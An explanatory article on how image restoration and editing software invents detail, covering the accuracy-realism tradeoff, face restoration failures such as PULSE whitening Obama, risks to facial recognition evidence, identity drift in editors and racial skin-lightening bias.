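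Suppose a pixel's brightness varies from scene to scene along a bell curve with a variance of 1, and the camera adds noise with the same variance. If brightness is measured from its average, the most accurate estimate is half the reading, with a mean squared error of 0.5. Posterior sampling doubles that error to 1. Multiplying the reading by about 0.71 instead gives the outputs the same spread as real pixels, with an error of only 0.59. Realism then adds 17 per cent to the error rather than 100 per cent, because the software only has to restore contrast to something the camera did record, even if imperfectly. The increase is much larger for details the camera missed.

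Ohayon, Michaeli and Elad (2024), in *Posterior-Mean Rectified Flow*, built a restoration method on this result. One network produces the most accurate picture it can, which is usually too smooth. A second network then sharpens that picture while changing it as little as possible on average. On a standard set of degraded face photographs, the method ranked first of 11 on two widely used scores, peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) for accuracy and Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) for realism. It scored 26.37 decibels on PSNR, where higher is better, and 37.46 on FID, where lower is better. DifFace, the next most realistic method, scored 38.43 on FID but only 24.80 decibels on PSNR, which corresponds to roughly 40 per cent more squared error. Evidently, the earlier methods could have been improved in both accuracy and realism. These scores are averages over many faces, so they do not show whether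 any particular face is right.

More recent methods let users choose how much accuracy to trade for realism. Zilberstein, Mardani and Segarra (2026), in *Flow Map Denoisers*, trained a single network with an adjustable setting that runs from accurate and smooth to sharp and less faithful. On pictures of animal faces with 90 per cent of the pixels missing, moving from the accurate end to the sharp end improved FID from 13.49 to 9.11 but lowered PSNR from 24.99 to 23.23 decibels, or about 50 per cent more squared error. Their proof that the setting gives the best possible tradeoff covers only simple bell-curve data. On photographs, the tradeoff was usually smooth but became irregular near the realistic end when the missing pixels formed one solid square. *Stage-wise Distortion-Perception Traversal in Zero-shot Inverse Problems with Diffusion Models* (2026) offers a similar control for diffusion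 models, and *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* (2026) covers the extension to compression, where bitrate is a third quantity to trade.

### Realism and uncertainty

In *Looks Too Good To Be True*, Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues (2024) prove that perfect perceptual quality requires uncertainty at least twice the "inherent uncertainty" of the restoration problem. This result is separate from the factor of two above because it uses different definitions of both quantities.

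*Uncertainty* here is the entropy power of the error, which measures how widely the possible errors are spread once the input is known:

*N* = e^(2*h*/*d*) / (2πe)

In this formula, *h* is the entropy of the error given the input, and *d* is the number of pixel values. The *inherent* uncertainty is the same quantity calculated for the true image instead of the error. It describes how wide a range of scenes is consistent with what the camera recorded.

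Blau and Michaeli measure *perceptual quality* by comparing all outputs with all real images. Cohen and colleagues use a stricter definition that makes the comparison separately for each input. A perfect score requires the outputs for each input to have the same distribution as the real images that could have produced it, which only posterior sampling achieves.

The factor of two follows from this requirement. Under posterior sampling, the output and the true image are independent draws from the same distribution, and the error is the difference between them. By a standard inequality, the entropy power of this difference is at least the sum of the two separate entropy powers. Those two are equal, so the error's entropy power is at least double either one, and exactly double for bell-curve distributions.

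Ohayon and colleagues' method does not contradict the theorem. Its outputs are realistic as a collection, but it produces almost the same picture from the same input every time, so it does not reproduce the range of possible scenes.

Cohen and colleagues tested the idea on programs that enlarge photographs and on diffusion models that fill in missing regions. No system combined high realism with low uncertainty. The entropy of a whole image is too hard to estimate reliably, so they measured uncertainty with a substitute based on how errors vary and occur together across pixels. Direct entropy estimates on 9×9-pixel patches showed the same trend.

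The paper uses uncertainty to measure hallucination, but output with low uncertainty can still be wrong. Entropy measures how spread out the errors are, not how large they are. Software that always gives the same output for the same input adds no spread, so its uncertainty equals the inherent minimum even if every output is wrong. A program that put a Squier logo on every blurred headstock would score as well on this measure as the most accurate program available.

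This also complicates the experiments. Several of the tested programs, including EDSR, return a single fixed output for each input. By the theorem's definition they all have the same uncertainty, so the measured differences between them must come from the substitute. The experiments are therefore weaker evidence for the theorem's explanation than for the claim that realistic systems make larger and more varied errors.

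The theorem also assumes a continuous range of possible images. With only two possible blocks, the entropy power is zero and doubling it still gives zero, so the figures of 3,600 and 7,200 depend on Blau and Michaeli's result instead. The measure also cannot locate a false detail. *CHEM* (2025), a paper on estimating hallucinations in image processing, groups it with methods that assess an entire model rather than regions of one image.

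### Can a non-generative network add content?

If the pursuit of realism causes false detail, software that does not pursue it might seem safe to use for evidence. Jenna Enbuska, head of marketing at the camera-software supplier Visidon, makes a claim of this kind about products that brighten and clean up surveillance video. They use a convolutional neural network (CNN), which calculates each output pixel by applying learned filters to the surrounding part of the input. The argument in Enbuska's *Generative AI vs. CNN-Based Low-Light Enhancement* has three steps:

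1. Generative models such as GANs and diffusion models fill in missing details by making assumptions about what could be there.
2. CNN-based enhancement only improves the signal that the camera captured: "Every processed pixel corresponds directly to the input data."
3. CNN-based enhancement therefore adds no new content, and its output remains a truthful record of the scene.

A later version, *Improving Visibility While Preserving Video Integrity*, recommends the technology for uses including law enforcement, border surveillance, military operations and autonomous driving. Neither article reports any test results.

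The description of generative models is fair, but the conclusion about CNNs does not follow, because an output pixel can depend on both the input and the training data. Enbuska explains that the network learns from noisy videos paired with clean versions of them. It therefore learns a prior about which clean pictures usually correspond to noisy ones.

Suppose that 90 per cent of the training blocks with an average of 100 are dark on the left. A network trained to minimise squared error will return the average of the two patterns, weighted by how common they are. The left pixels become 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 160 = 52, and the right pixels become 148. The input was a single number and contained no edge, but the output (52, 148, 52, 148) has one with 80 per cent of the full contrast. The output also passes the data consistency check, because its average is 100. If the true block was dark on the right,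 every pixel is wrong by 108 and the edge is reversed.

| Share of training blocks dark on the left | Output with the lowest squared error | Contrast, compared with a real edge | Error per pixel if the true block is dark on the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | (100, 100, 100, 100) | 0% | 60 |
| 60% | (88, 112, 88, 112) | 20% | 72 |
| 90% | (52, 148, 52, 148) | 80% | 108 |
| 99% | (41.2, 158.8, 41.2, 158.8) | 98% | 118.8 |

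The proof by Iagaru and colleagues assumes realistic outputs, so it does not cover an edge shown at 80 per cent strength. But a viewer could easily take that edge for a real one.

The prior can also outweigh the recording in low-light enhancement, where the camera records every pixel but with a lot of noise. Suppose a noisy recording of all four pixels is three times as likely to have come from a dark-right block as from a dark-left one. If dark-left blocks are nine times as common in training, the combined odds are three to one in favour of dark-left, and the network returns (70, 130, 70, 130), even though the recording weakly favours dark-right. In good light the recording would easily outweigh the prior, but Enbuska recommends enhancement for conditions in which noise "overwhelms the signal".

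Contrasting CNNs with generative models also confuses a network's design with the purpose of its training. Zilberstein and colleagues' adjustable system is a U-Net, a type of CNN, and the same trained network produces both the smooth and the sharp outputs. A buyer who knows only that a product uses a CNN cannot tell whether its developers trained it for accuracy or realism.

Enbuska is right that the type of software matters. When an edge is equally likely to run either way, a network trained to minimise squared error shows no edge, whereas a posterior sampler shows a full-strength edge that runs the wrong way half the time. Kim and colleagues likewise warn that emphasising realism can cause hallucinations, although they note that ordinary restoration networks also learn priors from data.

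However, the tendency to blur depends on the penalty used in training, and Enbuska does not say which one Visidon uses. If the penalty is the absolute error rather than its square, the best output for each pixel is the median of the possible values instead of the mean. If the dark-left pattern has a 60 per cent chance of being correct, the best output is then that full pattern (40, 160, 40, 160). This output is as sharp as a GAN's, but it is wrong 40 per cent of the time.

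Methods that choose the single most probable image have a similar weakness. Blau and Michaeli applied one to noisy handwritten digits, in a collection where about 9 per cent of the images were blank. Blank was the most common single image because the blanks were identical, while the digits all differed slightly. As the noise increased, the method replaced more of the real digits with clean, blank images, even though it used no generative model.

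Even when a network blurs its output, viewers may not recognise a faint edge as a sign of uncertainty. An output of (88, 112, 88, 112) could mean that the scene contained a low-contrast edge, or that two strong edges were possible and the network estimated one to be only slightly more likely. Repeated runs of a posterior sampler would reveal the ambiguity, but this network gives the same output every time.

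## Faces rebuilt from poor footage

Face restoration software turns a small, blurred or noisy picture of a face into a sharp one. Its prior is reliable for features that nearly all faces share, such as two eyes side by side and a mouth below the nose. It is much less reliable for the small differences between people, which a poor camera tends to lose first.

Software that enlarges a face from 16×16 to 128×128 pixels must produce 16,384 values per colour channel from 256 measurements. Each measurement is roughly the average of an 8×8 block of 64 unknown values. Changes to these values that leave the measurements the same form a null space of 16,128 dimensions. Most of those changes would produce something that is not a face, and a good prior excludes them. But an eye in the small picture may be only two or three pixels wide, so the software still has to fill in the shape of the eyelids and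 the line of the brow, and many different versions would look like a believable person.

Early "face hallucination" methods generally required the output to match the input when shrunk to the same size, have the general features of a face, and contain realistic fine detail, but a picture of the wrong person can meet all three requirements.

### PULSE and the photograph of Barack Obama

Menon, Damian and colleagues (2020), in *PULSE*, built a restoration method on StyleGAN, a GAN from the chip company Nvidia that generates faces of people who do not exist. StyleGAN turns a list of random numbers into a face, and PULSE searches for a list whose face fits the small picture:

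1. It picks a random list and generates a face from it.
2. It shrinks that face to the size of the input and measures the difference.
3. It adjusts the list to reduce the difference, then generates a new face, and repeats this for 100 steps.

The search stays close to the kind of list that StyleGAN normally receives, because other lists can produce distorted faces. The small picture is used only to check that the output is consistent with it, and never becomes part of the output. Menon and colleagues count a result as correct if it matches the small picture, even if it does not resemble the person photographed. When they started from different random lists, they obtained visibly different faces that all shrank to the same input. Duke University's press release, *Artificial Intelligence Makes Blurry Faces Look More Than 60 Times Sharper* (2020), therefore warned that the system could not identify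 anyone.

PULSE's faces were convincing. Forty people rated 128×128-pixel images for quality from 1 to 5, and PULSE averaged 3.60, compared with 3.74 for real photographs and 2.92 for the best earlier method. At 1024×1024, its faces scored higher than real ones on an automatic measure of naturalness. Neither test measured whether the output showed the right person.

In June 2020 Face Depixelizer, an online tool that runs PULSE, turned a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama into an image of a white man. The pixelated photograph was still recognisable as Obama, according to VICE's *This image of a white Barack Obama is AI's racial bias problem*. The Verge's *What a machine learning tool that turns Obama white can (and can’t)* (2020) reported that pictures of the actress Lucy Liu and the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez also produced white-looking faces.

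Researchers disagreed about the cause. PULSE's creators thought the bias probably came from StyleGAN's training photographs. The artist Mario Klingemann blamed PULSE's search, because he had got more varied faces from the same StyleGAN model by starting from different random points. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, attributed such bias to data and said it mattered more in a deployed product than in an academic paper. Deborah Raji, who studies AI accountability, replied that failing to test the system on people of colour was negligent, and that research sets the norms engineers later follow.

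Menon and colleagues then added a section on bias to their paper. They ran PULSE on photographs of people from several groups and recorded how often it found any face that matched the low-resolution input when shrunk. The rate was 79.2 per cent for Black people, 83.4 per cent for white people and 90.2 per cent for Latino people, the highest of any group. They concluded that these differences were not the main cause of the bias. The test could not establish this, because it counted a white face as a success if it matched a Black person's picture when shrunk.

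They also tried many random starting points, which made no apparent difference. This conflicts with Klingemann's result, though his search may have constrained StyleGAN less tightly. Their remaining explanation was StyleGAN itself, and they cite an analysis that classified 72.6 per cent of the faces it generated as white and 10.1 per cent as Black. If a pixelated picture fitted both groups equally well, and a search returned faces in those proportions, white faces would outnumber Black ones by about seven to one. Small pictures are often ambiguous in this way, because darker skin in bright light and lighter skin in dim light can produce the same pixel values.

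A more balanced generator would probably have returned a Black man more often, but not necessarily Obama. Klingemann told The Verge that millions of faces probably reduce to the same pixel pattern, and that all of them are equally "correct".

### GFP-GAN

*Towards Real-World Blind Face Restoration with Generative Facial Prior* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2021) criticised PULSE and similar methods for low fidelity, arguing that a short list of numbers holds too little information to guide an accurate restoration. The paper's own system, GFP-GAN, also takes facial detail from a version of StyleGAN but gives the input more influence.

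A U-Net first removes blur and noise. It then estimates which of StyleGAN's faces is closest to the input, and separately extracts information about what appears at each position. As StyleGAN builds the closest face, from coarse features to fine ones, GFP-GAN corrects half-finished versions of it:

corrected features = [*G*₁, *α* · *G*₂ + *β*]

*G*₁ and *G*₂ are two portions of StyleGAN's intermediate results, and *α* and *β* are adjustments calculated from the input. Adjusting *G*₂ keeps the face close to the input, while leaving *G*₁ unchanged keeps the face realistic. So some of the detail in a restored face comes from the generator's nearest equivalent and is not corrected position by position to match the input.

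Wang and colleagues also tried to preserve identity. During training, they used ArcFace, a face recognition network, to compare each restored face with the original, and penalised any difference. They had the originals because they had made the poor pictures from 70,000 good ones. Real security footage has no such original, so the software can only apply what it learned from other people's faces. GFP-GAN returns only one face for each input, whereas PULSE can return many.

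### Why a natural face can match the wrong person

A face recognition system converts each face into a *face embedding*, a list of numbers that it can compare with other lists. Developers train the network so that two pictures of the same person give similar lists even when the lighting or expression differs. The system in Das, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *CVBL-CCTV-Face Dataset for Real-World Face Enhancement and Recognition in Surveillance*, uses 512 numbers, scaled so that every list has length 1. The similarity *s* of two such lists is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers, which is 1 for identical lists. Some systems report the distance *d* between the lists instead:

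*d*² = 2 − 2*s*

*Verification* compares two faces and accepts them as the same person if their similarity exceeds a chosen threshold. *Identification* compares one face with a gallery, such as a police collection of mugshots, and returns the closest candidates. Without a threshold, identification always returns at least one candidate. In a live demonstration by Das and colleagues, three correct matches had similarities of 0.64 to 0.66, and the system gave a fourth person the wrong name with a similarity of 0.41.

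A simplified example with invented numbers shows how restoration can mislead such a system. Suppose each embedding has only three numbers, with person A's mugshot giving (1, 0, 0) and person B's giving (0, 1, 0). The third number represents anything that resembles neither. A blurred picture of A might give (0.40, 0.30, 0.87). A ranks first, but the similarity is only 0.40, so a threshold of 0.60 would reject the match. If a restoration program then adds eyes and a mouth that happen to resemble B's, the new picture might give (0.30, 0.80, 0.52). The system now reports B with a similarity of 0.80 because it is correctly measuring a face that is no longer A's.

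Restored faces often fail to match the original person when the input is very small. In *Personalized Face Super-Resolution with Identity Decoupling and Fitting* (2025), Yang, Guo and colleagues shrank photographs of 56 people by a factor of 16 in each direction, restored them with several methods, and used face verification software to compare the results with the originals. The software accepted as the same person only 50.3 per cent of the faces restored by CodeFormer, a popular program, and 73.0 per cent of those restored by another program, DifFace. CodeFormer's faces kept the same apparent gender in 95.2 per cent of cases but the same apparent race in only 64.8 per cent. *Collaborative Feature Aggregation for Face Super-Resolution and Robust Re-Identification* (2026) describes a restorer that gave finer detail than its rivals but failed to preserve the target's identity and gender. Both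 research teams were promoting competing methods, so they had reason to choose tests that exposed these weaknesses.

### The original-image rule

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) hosts a January 2026 reference document, *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence tools for Image Processing*, that warns users of facial recognition about these risks. The document, whose audience includes forensic face examiners, acknowledges that generative tools may help a search find the right person, but advises "extreme caution".

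The document's clearest example is a CCTV picture of a man whose mugshot was in the gallery. A search with the original picture returned the mugshot, though with a low score. After someone enlarged and unblurred the picture, a second search did not return the mugshot. The document points to a changed mouth shape and to new detail and colour around the eyes and mouth.

The document also warns of "high scoring imposters", people who were not in the picture but whose faces closely match the enhanced version. Subtle distortions in an enhanced face are more dangerous than obvious ones, because a user is likely to discard a face that looks twisted and trust one that looks natural. The tool may also alter the person's apparent age or racial features because of its training data.

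Anyone who uses these tools should therefore follow one rule: to decide whether a candidate is a possible match, compare the candidate with the original, unedited image and never with the AI's output. The rule would expose an enhanced face whose mouth visibly contradicts the footage. It is weaker in two other situations:

- **The search has already lost the right person.** In the CCTV example, an examiner who followed the rule after the second search would have compared the original only with the wrong people. Searching with the original as well, and keeping both candidate lists, would reduce this risk.
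- **The original is too poor to exclude a lookalike.** A candidate who resembles a data-consistent restoration may fit the blurred original too, so the comparison can show only that a match is possible.

The rule also requires an original image. *Surveillance Facial Image Quality Assessment* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used faces collected from three widely deployed surveillance cameras. These cameras switch on facial enhancement automatically in poor conditions and, in the mode used for the study, save only the face region. An examiner who receives such a picture may have no original to consult.

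The NIST document reports no known research on how widely investigators use generative tools with facial recognition. One CCTV example cannot show how often enhancement harms a search, but Das and colleagues provide some evidence. They used 1,581 real CCTV pictures of 130 people and measured how often the closest match in a gallery of good photographs was the right person.

| Picture used for the search | Right person ranked first, ready-made software | Right person ranked first, after further training on artificially degraded photographs |
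|---|---|---|
| CCTV picture without enhancement | 62.6% | Not applicable |
| CodeFormer | 57.7% | 59.2% |
| RestoreFormer++ | 59.5% | 67.5% |
| TSD-SR | 64.5% | 70.1% |
| PiSA-SR | 64.8% | 67.8% |

Two ready-made programs made identification worse and two improved it slightly. CodeFormer led to about 78 fewer correct identifications than the unenhanced pictures did. Further training helped every program, but part of that gain may come from training on people who also appear in the test. Das and colleagues describe the training and test identities as separate, yet their training set has 223 folders, which is also the total number of people in the collection. They call enhancement "a necessary preprocessing step", which is a stronger claim than these figures justify.

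### When restoration helps recognition

dos Santos, Laroca and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Face Super-Resolution and Recognition Through Multi-Feature Aggregation in Diffusion Models*, report much larger gains. Their system, FASR++, uses the fact that a surveillance camera often records the same person several times. It calculates an embedding from each of several poor pictures and merges them, which reduces errors specific to any one picture. A diffusion model then restores one of the pictures, guided by the merged embedding. FASR++ does this twice and averages the two results.

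The researchers tested it on 500 people from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and 90 people from Quis-Campi, a surveillance collection. They report verification as AUC, the chance that a random pair of pictures of the same person scores higher than a random pair of pictures of different people. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Picture compared with the gallery | CelebA: AUC | CelebA: right person ranked first | Quis-Campi: AUC | Quis-Campi: right person ranked first |
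|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resolution original | 0.885 | 11.8% | 0.815 | 31.1% |
| GFP-GAN | 0.865 | 19.8% | 0.789 | 17.8% |
| SR3, a diffusion model using one picture | 0.936 | 44.6% | 0.914 | 46.0% |
| FASR++ | 0.951 | 59.6% | 0.918 | 52.2% |

On the surveillance collection, GFP-GAN nearly halved the rate of correct identification, while FASR++ raised it by two-thirds. SR3 achieved most of that gain from a single picture, so the extra pictures FASR++ uses cannot fully explain its improvement.

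Restoration can improve recognition even though it adds no information about the person. A recognition network trained mainly on clear faces may make poor use of the information in a blurred one. Restoration can convert that information into a form the network handles better, and this benefit can outweigh the harm from invented detail. *Restore What Matters* (2026) supports this explanation. On long-range footage, restoring faces first and recognising them afterwards gave little improvement and worsened some results, whereas restoration designed for recognition improved every measure by more than 3 per cent.

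The FASR++ figures are limited because the same network, AdaFace, supplies both the embeddings that guide the restoration and those that score the result. The diffusion model can generate a recognisable face from an embedding alone, so some of the improvement may come from turning the merged embedding into a picture and then measuring it again. Searching the gallery directly with the merged embedding would be a useful comparison, but the published results do not include an identification rate for this.

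Real conditions would also be harder than the test. The researchers shrank the surveillance pictures artificially before restoring them, and a police gallery may hold far more than 90 people. The method also depends on knowing that all the poor pictures show the same person. If a tracking error adds a picture of a passer-by, the merged embedding will describe a blend of two people. Even in the test, the closest match on Quis-Campi was wrong 47.8 per cent of the time, and FASR++ performed particularly poorly with glasses, turned heads and uneven light.

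### Using photographs of a known person

Other systems obtain the missing detail from good photographs of the person in the footage. In *AlbumVSR*, Du, Wang and Chan (2026) give a video restoration model a personal album, from which it extracts an embedding-based description of the face and a map of the skin's texture. They tested it on deliberately degraded videos of 91 people, with albums of 3 to 21 photographs taken from other videos.

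The album raised the average similarity between restored and true faces to 0.670, from 0.586 for FlashVSR, the model that AlbumVSR builds on. Simple enlargement with a fixed formula, which adds no learned detail, scored 0.611, so FlashVSR made the videos look much sharper but left the faces less like the people they showed than simple enlargement did. AlbumVSR's gain over simple enlargement was 0.059. The best system without an album, SeedVR2, scored 0.642. Du and colleagues trained AlbumVSR with one recognition network and scored it with another, which makes their measurement more independent than the one for FASR++. They did not test real surveillance footage.

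Supplying an album of the person's photographs makes sense for a family video or a video call, where everyone knows who is in the picture. But if an investigator wants to find out whether blurred footage shows a particular suspect, supplying the suspect's photographs assumes part of the answer.

Du and colleagues tested an earlier version of their model with an album of the wrong person. Similarity to the true person fell from 0.661 with the correct album to about 0.573, which is worse than with no album at all. PSNR, a standard measure of accuracy across the whole frame, changed by only 0.03 decibels, so it barely reflected the change in the face.

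The problem is more severe in the system by Yang and colleagues, which masks the face in the blurred input and rebuilds it from an embedding and a reference photograph. When they fitted the embedding to pictures of person A and used it to restore pictures of person B, the results had A's facial features with B's background and style. With the correct person's embedding, the system passed verification 89.6 per cent of the time, far more often than the programs that relied on the blurred face. This is useful if the person's identity is already certain, but the results are nearly worthless as evidence of identity because the likeness comes mainly from the photographs supplied.

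The strength of a match as evidence depends on how much more often it occurs when the footage shows the suspect than when it shows someone else. Suppose, with invented figures, that unenhanced footage of the suspect passes a similarity threshold 40 per cent of the time and footage of other people passes 4 per cent of the time. A match is then ten times as likely if the footage shows the suspect. If restoring the footage with the suspect's photo album raises those rates to 90 and 60 per cent, a match is only 1.5 times as likely, so it is weaker evidence even though the system recognises the suspect more often.

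FASR++ avoids this form of circularity when its extra pictures come from the same footage, because they show the unknown person and not the suspect. When the pictures come from a suspect's album, the restored frame contains only what was already in the footage and the album, plus whatever the software invented. An investigator who has the album and the original footage can compare them directly.

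## Edits that change more than was asked

Restoration software adds detail because the input lacks it. An instruction-based editor often starts from a photograph in which the face, logo or building is already sharp, and still changes one of them.

Suppose a user uploads a portrait and asks the editor to add glasses. The result can go wrong in several ways:

- **Identity drift** is a change in who or what the picture shows that the edit did not call for. The man now wears glasses, but his nose is narrower and he looks like his own cousin. Objects can drift too, as the Auckland bass did when its maker changed.
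- **Unintended change outside the edited region** affects things the request did not concern, such as the wording of a poster on the wall behind him.
- **A failed edit** leaves out the requested change, so the man has no glasses.

Identity drift and unintended changes outside the edited area both count as unrequested content. A failed edit that leaves the photograph unchanged does not, because the photograph is still accurate. *VibeEdit* (2026) separately scores whether the edit was completed, whether unrelated content was preserved and how good the edited area looks. *GEditBench v2* (2026), a benchmark for image editors, uses an automated judge that checks for accidental changes only in areas the instruction did not target. This check would miss a narrower nose if the user had asked for a new facial expression, because the whole face would then be a target. Researchers therefore usually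 measure identity drift in people by comparing face embeddings.

### Why an editor redraws parts nobody mentioned

Many current editors work on a compressed version of the picture, called a latent. In *Why Do DiT Editors Drift?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) divide such an editor into two components. A variational autoencoder (VAE) converts the picture into a latent. A diffusion transformer (DiT), a type of diffusion model, then produces an edited latent, which the VAE converts back into pixels. Compression loses some detail, so a picture that passes through the VAE comes back slightly different even if nobody edits it.

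The DiT can change much more. It starts from noise, like other diffusion models, and regenerates the entire latent, so it redraws the wall behind the man even when the request is only about his glasses.

An instruction may also not specify how much of the image should change. "Make it evening" should alter nearly every pixel and "remove the cup" only a few, but "make her look like a chief executive" does not specify whether her hair or the lighting should change. Some requests, such as extending a photograph of a ship beyond its edges, require the editing model to invent content. In both cases, the model fills in the missing details based on patterns learned from its training data.

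*PaintBench* (2026) measured over-editing by dividing the number of pixels that changed by the number that needed to change, so a perfect edit scores 1. In pictures of about a million pixels, editors typically changed 1 to 8 times the necessary area when the target covered at least 65,536 pixels, and 50 to 1,400 times when it covered fewer than 1,024. An editor that altered every pixel to recolour a 750-pixel spot would score about 1,400. The ratio counts any pixel whose colour moved beyond a small tolerance, so a faint tint over the whole picture raises it as much as a redrawn background.

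### How drift builds up over repeated edits

People often edit in steps, and each output becomes the next input. The simplest test of accumulated drift is to ask an editor to change nothing, several times in a row. Wang and colleagues split the change in one such round into two parts:

*E*(*D*(*G*(*z*))) − *z* = [*G*(*z*) − *z*] + [*E*(*D*(*G*(*z*))) − *G*(*z*)]

Here *z* is the latent of the current picture, and *G*(*z*) is the latent the DiT returns. *D* decodes a latent into pixels, and *E* encodes the pixels again for the next round. The first bracket is the part of the change caused by the DiT, and the second is the part caused by the VAE.

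Wang and colleagues ran each component alone in a loop for ten rounds. The DiT caused most of the drift in coarse patterns, which carry colour, style and overall structure. The VAE's error was steadier and relatively stronger in fine detail. They conclude that the DiT is the main source of changes in meaning, whereas other researchers had mainly blamed repeated encoding and decoding.

After each edit, their remedy adjusts the coarse patterns towards a running average from earlier rounds. They tested it on four editors with 120 images. The table gives structural similarity to the original photograph (1 means identical) after ten requests to change nothing, averaged over three categories of subject.

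| Editor | Without the remedy | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2 Klein 9B | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Seedream 4.0 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Qwen Image 2.0 | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| SD3-UE | 0.02 | 0.46 |

The detailed FLUX.2 results suggest that the VAE matters more than this conclusion implies. In that editor, the remedy also skips the VAE's decoding and encoding between rounds, and a separate test measured the effect of skipping those steps alone. On LPIPS, a measure of perceived difference where 0 means identical, photographs averaged 0.40 after ten ordinary rounds, 0.32 with the VAE steps skipped and 0.23 with the full remedy. Skipping the VAE steps therefore produced about half of the improvement for photographs, and it produced more than four-fifths for illustrations. LPIPS also responds to texture, so the DiT may still cause most changes in meaning.

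*On-Policy Self-Distillation for Multi-Turn Image Editing* (Zhao, Zhuo and Elhoseiny, 2026) offers an explanation for why the errors grow. Developers train editors on clean source images, but from the second edit onwards the input is the editor's own output, which has flaws that the training images lacked. When Zhao and colleagues trained an open editor, Qwen-Image-Edit, on its own repeated outputs, the share of ten-edit sessions in which every step succeeded rose from 3 to 44 per cent.

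Some models mostly avoid this kind of drift. In the same test of 100 sessions, OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 got through all ten edits 96 per cent of the time and Google's Nano Banana Pro 91 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for GPT-Image-2's predecessor, GPT-Image-1.

However, the automated judge in that test compared each picture with the one before it, not with the original, so a face that changed a little at every step could pass all ten checks. In *Persistent Identity Preservation in Generative Image Models*, Ren, Zhang and Xia (2026) compared edited faces with an average embedding from several photographs of the person. Similarity fell from about 0.71 at the start to 0.53 after four edits for GPT-Image-2, and from 0.65 to 0.50 for Google's Nano Banana 2.

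Part of this decline may come from the requested edits rather than from drift, since they included adding sunglasses and zooming out, which could lower the similarity even between two real photographs of the same person. Ren and colleagues also tested GPT-Image-2 with Phota Identity, a product that stores a profile of each person. Similarity then fell only from about 0.79 to 0.70, so roughly half of the original decline seems avoidable.

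Ren and colleagues work for Phota Labs, which makes that product. Their test favours it because they built both the stored profile and the reference embedding from the same photographs, whereas GPT-Image-2 had only the picture it was editing. They also asked people who knew the subjects to choose between outputs, and these raters preferred Phota's. This comparison does not use embeddings, but it covers only ten subjects.

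### A high identity score without an edit

Surgeons sometimes show patients a simulated result before a cosmetic operation. In *Localize, Don't Beautify*, Ilyosbekov (2026) tested how five commercial editing services simulate a facelift of the jaw and neck or a change to the nose, using 15 synthetic faces. The identity column gives the similarity between face embeddings before and after the edit, and the other columns give the average colour change in the area that was supposed to change.

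| Editor | Median identity, both procedures | Change in jaw and neck, facelift | Change in nose, nose surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX 3 | 0.862 | 0.9 | 7.3 |
| Nano Banana 2.1 | 0.842 | 3.8 | 6.9 |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro | 0.803 | 5.0 | 8.4 |
| GPT Image 2.6 Flare | 0.777 | 6.3 | 8.2 |
| GPT Image 2.6 Sunburst | 0.761 | 6.8 | 8.5 |

FLUX 3 had the highest identity score largely because it returned most of the facelift photographs almost unchanged. A copy of the input preserves identity perfectly, so an identity score is informative only alongside a measure of whether the edit happened. However, FLUX 3 did edit the noses, and in those images it left the upper face nearly untouched and still had the highest identity score of the five models, at 0.813.

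Conversely, a correctly made edit, such as a requested new nose, lowers the similarity score because the person looks different. The score cannot separate this intended change from identity drift.

Ilyosbekov therefore also measured change in a protected area, mainly the forehead and eyes. Every request included an instruction not to smooth skin, remove wrinkles or change the person's identity. In the facelift test, every editor except FLUX 3 still changed the protected area roughly 60 to 90 per cent as much as the jaw and neck. Some outputs had smoother foreheads and fewer wrinkles around the eyes. A patient who saw such a preview might expect an improvement that surgery on the jaw could not produce.

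This was a small pilot with one output for each combination of face, editor and method, and no surgeon rated the results. One of the tested editors, GPT Image 2.6 Sunburst, had also made the "before" pictures by adding sagging jaws and unusual noses to artificial faces.

### Skin tone and apparent race

In *PULSE*, faces became whiter when the input was a tiny, pixelated picture. Seo, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*, found a similar shift when the input was a clear portrait. They chose 84 photographs, one for each combination of seven racial groups, two genders and six age groups. Each of three open image editors then applied 20 instructions to every photograph, producing 5,040 pictures. The instructions asked for an occupation, such as doctor or cleaner, or a circumstance, such as pregnancy or using a wheelchair. None asked for a different race, gender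 or skin tone.

Two AI models compared each edited image with its source and found lighter skin in 62 to 71 per cent of the edited images, depending on the editor. The rate was 72 to 75 per cent for Indian and Black people, 54 per cent for East Asian people and 44 per cent for white people. Apparent race changed in 14 per cent of the pictures of Indian people and 1 per cent of those of white people.

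Human raters saw the same pattern but a weaker effect. Thirty people rated a sample of the pictures on a five-point scale where 3 meant no change in skin tone and higher scores meant lighter skin. Their average scores for the three editors ranged from 3.18 to 3.22, compared with 3.46 to 3.64 from the AI judges for the same pictures. The human scores still differed significantly between racial groups, so the racial disparity is better supported than the claim that about two-thirds of edits lighten skin.

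The human raters also gave lower scores than the AI judges for how well the editors followed the instruction. For one editor, Step1X-Edit, the human scores averaged 2.97 out of 5 and the AI scores averaged 3.90, so a study that relies on AI judges may miss failed edits.

#### Describing the person in the prompt

The researchers then added a description of the person to the instruction. An AI model wrote the description from the source photograph, listing visible features, including skin tone, facial structure, eyes, nose, lips and hair, without naming a racial group. The researchers report results for FLUX.2-dev, the editor with the most racial drift. Its race-change score, on a scale from 1 (no change) to 5, fell by 1.48 points for Black people, 1.23 for Indian people and 1.08 for Latino people, but by only 0.06 for white people.

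The direction of this result is plausible, because the description supplies details that the editor would otherwise take from its prior. The size of the effect is doubtful. The reported reductions average 0.87 points across the seven groups, but FLUX.2-dev's average score before the change was 1.62. Since no score can go below 1, the average reduction across equally sized groups could be at most 0.62. The published reductions may come from an unrepresentative subset or an unexplained calculation.

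The added description also leaves the correction to the user. A Black user would have to describe features that the photograph already shows, while portraits of White people needed almost no correction.

### Retinal scans that no longer show the same eye

Medical researchers use AI image editors to show how a patient's scan might look if a disease progressed. The edited scan is useful only if it still shows the same patient. In *When the Edit Changes the Patient*, Posada, Karbole and colleagues (2026) tested whether edited scans do, using optical coherence tomography, which shows the layers of the retina in cross-section. Their dataset contained 43,165 scans from 6,157 eyes of people with age-related macular degeneration, a disease that damages central vision.

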